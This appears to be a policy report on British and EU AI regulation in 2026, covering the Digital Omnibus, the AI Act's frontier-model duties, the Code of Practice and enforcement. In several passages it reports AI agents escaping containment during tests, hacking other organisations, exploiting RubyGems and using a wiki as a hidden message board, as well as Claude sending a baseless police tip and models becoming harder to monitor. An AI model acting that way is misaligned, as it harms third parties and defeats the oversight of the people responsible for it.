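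Its first report came out five weeks later. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor the disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when officials think a model is less safe than its developer does. They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

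1. no definition of acceptable harm, or of how much risk is too much;
2. no legal power to obtain models for testing;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
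8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The bill planned in 2024 would have given the institute access to models, helping it verify developers' claims about them. It might have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, because a duty to hand over a model before release does not govern how a company contains it before then. Ministers who wanted to revive the bill would therefore need to extend it to cover containment, although they could have done that more quickly by amending an existing Act.

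Incident reporting also relies on voluntary disclosure, because developers in Britain have no general duty to report incidents. Butcher mentions a case in which Anthropic's Claude, during testing, tried to send the police a tip about an unsolved murder without having any real information. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it.

The title *Guardrails for growth* reflects an economic argument. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It thought Britain would miss out on much of this if people did not trust the technology, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. It also hoped Britain could sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries. Kyle had made a similar argument to defend the institute's work in February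 2025, the month his government reportedly shelved the bill. The committee used this argument to call for legal powers, so an interest in growth does not by itself explain why ministers held back.

The MPs accepted that a British law would have limits, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. They proposed combining rules for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They wanted the government to act at home in the short and medium term while it worked on the convention.

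### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham chose a different order. On 30 November he told senior MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript that Byrne, chair of the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, published. He had just received the institute's letter about the danger of losing oversight of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

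- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The demand that AI do what people want is the hardest to meet. The institute's directors had told Burnham the day before that nobody knows how to ensure this consistently. Taken literally, the demand would keep developers from releasing their most capable systems until someone learned how, a stricter rule than anything governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. Diplomats are more likely to treat it as an aim than as a binding rule.

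The guardrails on openness and independent checks are more practical and correspond to several of the MPs' ten gaps. If governments turned them into law, developers would have to report incidents and submit to outside examination. But the guardrails leave out liability, whistleblowers, and who could "step in" to halt a model and under what power.

For the time being, Burnham relied on persuasion. He questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks.

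At home, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will impose tougher security rules on data centres, IT contractors and essential services such as health, energy and water. Organisations it covers will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible, Burnham also promised an amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. These are useful defences, but the bill as he described it would not require an AI developer to report that its own agents had escaped from a test.

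A dedicated AI bill would have to wait for international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason is that dangerous models mostly come from abroad, and those that people can download cross borders freely, as Narayan had argued in October. Common standards would also make it harder for a developer to avoid strict rules by moving elsewhere, a risk that was part of the worry behind the 2025 delay.

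The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, and Trump, as Butcher notes, thinks they should largely police themselves. He could refuse to sign the compact or agree only to a weak version. The EU and California have imposed some duties on frontier developers without waiting for a global agreement. Britain could at least have published a draft bill while it negotiated, which would have shown other governments what the guardrails meant in practice.

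### A change of policy or of language

The language changed quickly. In February 2026 Narayan described the Bletchley summit to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as "a very insular, elite conversation" and welcomed a shift towards harms people were already experiencing. In July he told MPs that existential harm from AI had a low probability, but that he took it seriously because the damage would be so great. By October he was speaking of crossing into an age of superintelligence, and by the end of November the prime minister was warning about AI that could improve itself without human direction.

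The incidents were not the only cause. Burnham became prime minister in the summer, and Byrne cited a Financial Times report of 2 July that Burnham's team was worried about uncritical, American-style enthusiasm for technology. The report came before the Hugging Face break-in became a political issue in Britain. The break-in, the loss of access and the institute's letter probably strengthened a view that the new leadership already held.

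The state's capacity also grew. Narayan gained a seat at the Cabinet table, and the October Budget gave the institute more money. These changes go beyond language and may improve the advice that ministers receive. But the law on frontier models did not change, so in late 2026, as in early 2025, a developer could legally refuse to let the institute test its next model. Ministers reportedly held the bill back in early 2025 to stay close to Washington. Burnham's government had a very different purpose in late 2026, when it was holding the bill back for an agreement that Washington would have to accept.

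The delay favours less careful developers. A company that gives the institute several weeks with a new model may release it later than a rival that gives it none, and British law does not offset that disadvantage. But ministers gave both kinds of company the same freedom, reportedly to keep AI companies in Britain regardless of how careful they were.

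## The European Union postpones parts of its AI Act

While Britain kept putting off a law on frontier models, the European Union passed a much broader AI law in 2024 and then postponed large parts of it. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before makers of hiring software and other "high-risk" systems were due to meet the AI Act's strictest rules. The Omnibus gave them until December 2027, and makers of products with AI built in until August 2028. It also relaxed several smaller duties, although legislators rejected some of the European Commission's proposed cuts and added a new ban.

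### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. It sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a few uses outright, such as some forms of social scoring, and treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The second is AI that helps keep a regulated product safe, such as a medical device or a lift. Chatbots and image generators mostly face lighter duties to disclose the use of AI, and spam filters face almost none.

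A company that makes a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them, check its training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must show that it meets these requirements. Most makers of stand-alone systems can assess this themselves, but some regulated products need a check by an outside body.

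The Omnibus postponed rules on the use of AI in sensitive settings. It left in place the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. Those duties include the EU's main rules on catastrophic risk.

### Why the EU reopened the Act

The campaign to simplify EU law began before Trump returned to office, and AI was only a small part of it. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on European competitiveness. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, he argued that heavy regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage and that accumulated rules make it harder to enter a market. That November, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed ten packages of changes. They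 covered farming, defence, chemicals and cars as well as digital law, according to the Council of the EU's announcement of 29 June 2026.

By 2025, the harmonised standards that the AI Act relies on were also late. These are technical specifications written by European standards bodies, and regulators presume that a company following them meets the corresponding legal duties. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy, and a regulator may later disagree. Some governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

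Between 16 September and 14 October 2025, the Commission asked for evidence on its plans for digital law. Niestadt reports that several business groups wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. Small companies asked more for guidance, tools and simpler compliance than for changes to the law.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, five weeks after the consultation closed. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. Two months earlier, Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal. The Commission's own guidelines also call for one when there is a choice between policies, and postponing only the duties that depended on missing standards was an obvious alternative.

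### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on the availability of standards. Once it had confirmed that standards or other tools were available, makers of stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply, and makers of products a year. Even without that confirmation, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

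Parliament and the Council, where ministers from member governments sit, dropped the link and made those two final deadlines the starting dates. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but they also guarantee the longest delay the Commission had proposed, because the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that two rounds of talks with the Council failed. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the two sides were still arguing in late April about products that already have their own safety laws. Business organisations wanted those laws, rather than the AI Act, to cover AI in such products.

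Negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May. They took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission may waive particular duties under the AI Act only where existing law protects people at least as well.

The table compares the main provisions of the final law with the Commission's proposal and the original Act.

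| Provision | Commission's proposal | Final law | Compared with the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Start once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Relaxed |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | Start once standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 | Relaxed |
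| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments promote it; companies have no duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level | Relaxed |
| Registration of systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolish | Keep, with fewer details | Mostly kept |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Allow for more systems and more organisations | Allow, but only where strictly necessary | Relaxed |
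| Simpler rules for small companies | Extend to somewhat larger ones | Extend to somewhat larger ones | Relaxed |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six extra months | Four extra months, to 2 December 2026 | Relaxed |
| Systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Tightened |
| AI Office's supervision of certain AI systems | Extend | Extend, with detailed powers to inspect and fine | Tightened |

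Registration matters because companies decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. A system in a sensitive field can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. The Commission's proposal would have let companies make that judgement without registering the system. Campaign groups, doctors and data protection authorities objected, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that negotiators restored the duty to register.

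However, the entry will contain less than before. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the deletions in the text of the Act. A company no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The public will still see which exemption a company has claimed, but only officials can ask for the full assessment behind it.

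The AI Office gained responsibility for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it would supervise hiring software that OpenAI sold based on its own model, while a national authority would supervise similar software that an unrelated start-up built on the same model. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and demand access to a system. They can also fine companies and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. Legislators promised the Office adequate resources but left the amount to the EU budget. Its new powers will have limited use for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until the duties on those systems begin.

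Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Abstentions rose from 23 in March to 174. Supporters of the Omnibus had a comfortable majority throughout, unlike the governments in Gravey and Jordan's study of environmental law, but the abstentions suggest that enthusiasm had cooled.

### What the delay means for a maker of hiring software

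Suppose Larch, a company with 150 staff, sells software that ranks job applicants for private employers. Employment is one of the sensitive fields, and Larch can't claim the exemption for narrow tasks because its software profiles people.

Under the 2024 timetable, any new product Larch launched from 2 August 2026 would have had to comply fully with the Act. Larch would have had to examine its data for bias against women or older applicants, for instance, and explain to employers how to use the rankings and where they were unreliable. It would also have had to register the product, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Employers would have had to assign a competent person to oversee the software and tell applicants that they were using it.

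The Omnibus changed little in this list, apart from letting a company of Larch's size run a simpler quality management system. Before its other duties begin, Larch may also use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias, provided that no other data will do and it protects the information. The larger change is in the dates. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started, unless their design later changes significantly. When legislators postponed the start date, they also postponed the cut-off for this exemption.

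| When Larch launches its product | Under the 2024 timetable | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt until a significant redesign after 2 August 2026 | Exempt until a significant redesign after 2 December 2027 |
| March 2027 | Must comply at launch | Exempt until a significant redesign after 2 December 2027 |
| January 2028 | Must comply at launch | Must comply at launch |

The sixteen-month delay could permanently exempt the product Larch launched in March 2027. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) confirms that a company may keep selling copies of an exempt system as long as its design stays the same. Larch could therefore still sell the March 2027 version to a new employer in 2029. If Larch had designed the software for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stayed the same.

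Software companies change their products often, so many exemptions may not last long, depending on what regulators consider a significant change. Meanwhile, Larch has a reason to avoid improvements that might count as significant, including some that would make its rankings fairer. Data protection and discrimination law still protect applicants, but it is hard for them to show that software treated them unfairly if nobody had to test or document it.

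Most of this relief doesn't reward lighter safeguards. Larch would get the same exemption in March 2027 even if it had tested its product thoroughly. But a company close to the cut-off could benefit from testing less. Suppose a rival could launch in November 2027 with little testing or in January 2028 with proper testing. Only the earlier launch would qualify for the exemption, so the rule would reward lighter safeguards, though no legislator intended this. The original Act created the same incentive around August 2026, and the Omnibus moved it to a later date. Giving late-2027 products a fixed period to comply would have avoided the problem.

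### Missing standards or deregulation

Supporters of the Omnibus had a good argument for some delay. Legislators wrote in the preamble that late standards and late appointments of national authorities threatened to raise costs and prevent the high-risk rules from working properly. The EU's main advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups also backed tying the timing of the rules to the standards. Data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing such problems, although they opposed several of the cuts.

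Governments are partly to blame for the delay, since they were slow to appoint authorities and then voted in the Council to postpone the rules. The problem is still real for companies trying to comply, but it is a poor reason to weaken duties they can meet without technical standards, such as teaching staff about AI or entering a system in a register.

Much of the estimated saving from the Commission's proposal was unrelated to the missing standards. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected its changes to the AI Act to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending the duty on AI literacy. The new timetable would have saved between €68 million and €204 million. The final law probably saves less than the proposal would have, because companies still have a weaker version of the literacy duty.

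Even the full amount would be small relative to the EU's economy. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the value added by the information and communications technology sector alone at €791 billion in 2022. But the estimates cover administrative costs, and Draghi was also worried about companies that never enter a market because of the rules. Researchers disagree about how far the AI Act has this effect. Niestadt cites some who fear it could slow innovation and others who expect clear rules to give companies and customers more confidence.

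Critics thought the EU was giving way to large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The best evidence for this is the overlap between what industry asked for and what it got. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, wanted fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and legislators adopted both. CCIA Europe also welcomed wider use of sensitive data to correct bias, which the final law allows under strict conditions.

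The matching dates are weaker evidence than they appear, because they were already the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal. Industry also lost several arguments. CCIA Europe wanted existing systems to have a full year to start marking AI-generated content, but legislators cut the Commission's proposed six months to four. Two telecommunications associations wanted the high-risk rules to start a year after the standards were ready and supported ending registration for exempt systems, but they got neither. Business groups that wanted product safety laws to take over from the AI Act clearly won only on machinery.

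Draghi's report and the Budapest declaration both came before Trump took office, so American pressure does not explain how the campaign began. It could still have affected how far the Commission went in November 2025. The voting record can't show whether it did, because European companies and governments wanted many of the same changes for their own reasons.

The two members who steered the law through Parliament described it differently. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said it had extended some timelines while preserving "the AI Act's architecture". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara's description fits the text better, since the bans and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place and most of the high-risk duties will eventually apply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*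 also notes that the Act's transparency duties still started on 2 August 2026. But the makers of high-risk systems would first notice the delay, which Kokalari emphasized.

The European consumer organisation BEUC had complained that the Commission's proposals went far beyond the "targeted modification" it claimed. That criticism was fair of the proposal but less fair of the final law, because Parliament and the Council had restored registration and the strict test for using sensitive data. The missing standards justified delaying the high-risk rules, though not necessarily by sixteen months for every duty. The looser rules on staff knowledge of AI and the relief for larger companies were fairly modest deregulation.

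### Competitiveness in the autumn of 2026

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, and spent much of it on how Europe could compete. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs their meetings, wanted Europeans to adopt AI faster and depend less on others for critical technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe's technological independence would require at least €500 billion of investment. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted faster decisions and wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe.

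These arguments differ from the case for the Omnibus. If Europe's companies mainly lack capital and computing power, postponing rules on hiring software will do little to help them catch up with American developers. It may even help those developers, who also sell AI in Europe and receive the same relief.

Safety remained on the leaders' agenda. Costa also called for supervision and international cooperation, and said leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. Later in November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

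Competition remained an urgent concern. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the envoy's blueprint called for Europe to lead in transforming the industries where AI has the most potential.

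The Commission was still looking for more rules to simplify. In October von der Leyen had proposed that companies should report the same data to authorities only once, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses* (2026). The Commission is also examining the combined effect of the EU's digital laws on competitiveness in a broader review, the Digital Fitness Check. It plans to propose any further changes in the second half of its term, which runs to 2029. Legislators could therefore be considering a new proposal just as the high-risk rules are about to start in December 2027. Companies that expect another postponement have a reason to delay spending on compliance, and if enough of them do, they can again argue that they are not ready.

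## What the European Union still requires of frontier developers

The Omnibus left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Within a month it had demanded information from developers, and by October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other organisations. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation into either company or announced a fine.

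### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act has separate rules for models, such as GPT-5.5, and for the products, or "systems", that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. The rules on models apply to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, images or video.

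Stricter duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

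The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold, but developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A new model just below the threshold could therefore be more dangerous than GPT-4 was. As training methods improve, the Commission will more often need to use its power to add models below the threshold.

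### What developers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models. A developer must document how it trained and tested its model and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

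Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, against attack.

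The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of what the EU requires resembles what companies promised in Seoul, but companies can now be fined for failing to do it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The extra time matters little for frontier models because developers replace them every few months.

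Under the Act, a developer may release a model without a licence or the AI Office's approval, and no official has to test it first.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not amend the articles that define systemic risk or set these duties, but it removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a formal legal act that made them valid across the EU. These codes are voluntary documents that explain how to meet the duties. The European Parliament and Council of the EU noted that codes have "limited legal effect", since following one does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. A developer may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

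The Omnibus strengthened enforcement against frontier developers, but not on catastrophic risk, because the AI Office's new powers to enter business premises and impose daily penalties apply to systems, not to models. If the Office suspected that ChatGPT was hiding from users that they were talking to a machine, officials could inspect OpenAI's European offices. If they were investigating how OpenAI had assessed the risks of the underlying model, they would have to rely on documents, interviews and access to the model.

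### How the Code of Practice took shape

Article 55 requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" risks but doesn't explain how. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill the gap. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they drew on contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups, governments and others. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

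The experts weakened some demands between drafts. The December draft required every developer of a frontier model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), made that assessment optional. Britain had told its AI Security Institute to stop working on bias a month earlier, although nothing shows that one decision influenced the other. The March draft also contained no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of whether a developer is keeping its commitments, and said not to expect any in the final version. The experts said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, so officials would get fuller accounts from developers but no common measure for comparing them.

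The final Code has ten commitments for models with systemic risk, down from 16 in the March draft, partly because the experts merged several of them. They kept outside evaluation, incident reporting and the duty to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

It is hard to establish who asked for each change. Developers had an interest in avoiding numerical targets, but some testing experts might also have opposed them. Evaluation methods were still undeveloped, and a poor target can encourage companies to train their models to pass the test.

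### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Its text, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, takes a developer through roughly these steps:

1. **Write a safety framework.** The developer explains how it will assess risks, what level it will accept and when it will test during development. It sends the framework to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year.
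2. **Identify the risks.** It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks specific to the model.
3. **Measure them.** The developer tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.
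4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The decision must include a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced it.
5. **Add safeguards.** These may include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and releasing it in stages. The developer must also protect the model against theft by insiders and outside criminals.
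6. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, the developer normally submits a report that describes its tests and justifies its decision.
7. **Keep watching.** After release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In the fourth step, the company, not the AI Office, sets the acceptable level of risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments. But the company has to justify its choice to the Office, which can question it and, since August 2026, overrule it. The public sees less than the Office does, because a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and reports only where necessary for managing systemic risk. By METR's count, Mistral had not published a safety framework, and it might be able to comply with the Code without publishing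 a full one.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part but objected that other requirements would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore prove in another way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. This was an unusual place to draw the line for a company that critics often accuse of weak safeguards, since it accepted the rules on catastrophic risk and rejected the ones about paperwork and other people's creative work.

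Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, though it must still obey the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

### What signing earns

The Commission promises signatories to the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and its *General FAQ* adds that they "benefit from increased trust". A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. The July 2025 guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

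Here a government gives easier treatment to developers that promise stricter safeguards. A signatory would not lose this treatment by tightening its safeguards, so it does not reward lighter ones. But it rewards stronger safeguards imperfectly, because it depends on signing. Meta, which has not signed, could match every measure in the safety chapter and still face more questions. A signatory could promise a great deal and do less if nobody checked.

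Uuk reports that several campaign groups complained in a November letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Companies in regular contact with the AI Office may also receive lighter treatment, whatever their safeguards. When the Commission sent its first formal requests in August, it left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them, the technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission had been in talks with those two companies since at least the end of July. If the two were among those left out, which the Commission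 would not say, they avoided formal questions for about six weeks soon after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The AI Office before and after 2 August 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask developers for help but not compel them, so the EU's attempts to examine Anthropic's Mythos relied on the company's cooperation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

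*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The prospect of legal compulsion may have helped ENISA get access. But Britain's AI Security Institute had examined Mythos before its release without any legal power to require access, which supports Narayan's argument that developers share models with testers whose work they value.

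The EU also has fewer testers than Britain. Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

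Only eight national governments had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be its point of contact on AI, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This slowness does less damage to the duties on general-purpose models than it did to the high-risk rules, because the Commission alone enforces those duties and can act against OpenAI without waiting for national governments.

Cornelißen lists four main powers over models, which the Commission had used very unevenly by 6 December:

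| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies from late August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, or have experts test it | None announced |
| Order measures | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

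The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative but thinks the requests show that officials now expect companies to be ready.

Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, after many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none at all. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Officials wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request receives another and can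 then face a fine. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

### Which incidents count

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and urged the Office to be more active.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent security researchers, who made the incident public in September, say the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered weakness. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

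Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to a Reuters article cited by Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not. The Commission would not tell journalists when any report arrived. The timing matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before they acknowledged it in public.

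OpenAI may not have broken any rules in the RubyGems case. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be for a developer to have to report it. The Code's five-day deadline applies only to serious breaches, and OpenAI did not accept that one had occurred. If developers judge seriousness for themselves, officials will tend to hear about incidents that are too large to hide and miss smaller ones that might have warned them. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing examples of what it expects developers to report.

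### From requests to investigations

On 11 September Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. These statements were much tougher than anything the Commission had said about AI while arguing for the Omnibus.

Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on 9 October, and Virkkunen discussed them publicly a few days later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that officials wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models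 are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Four months is a short time in EU enforcement, and the Commission needs evidence that would survive in court, so the lack of a fine is only a weak sign that it is reluctant to enforce. Inaction would be a stronger sign if the replies showed a clear breach.

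A larger obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, an approach Stanciuc's report also mentions. The Commission's case would be easier if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers work done before release. If the exemption protects such tests, EU law would have much the same gap before release as the bill Britain planned in 2024.

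## The AI summits in Paris and New Delhi
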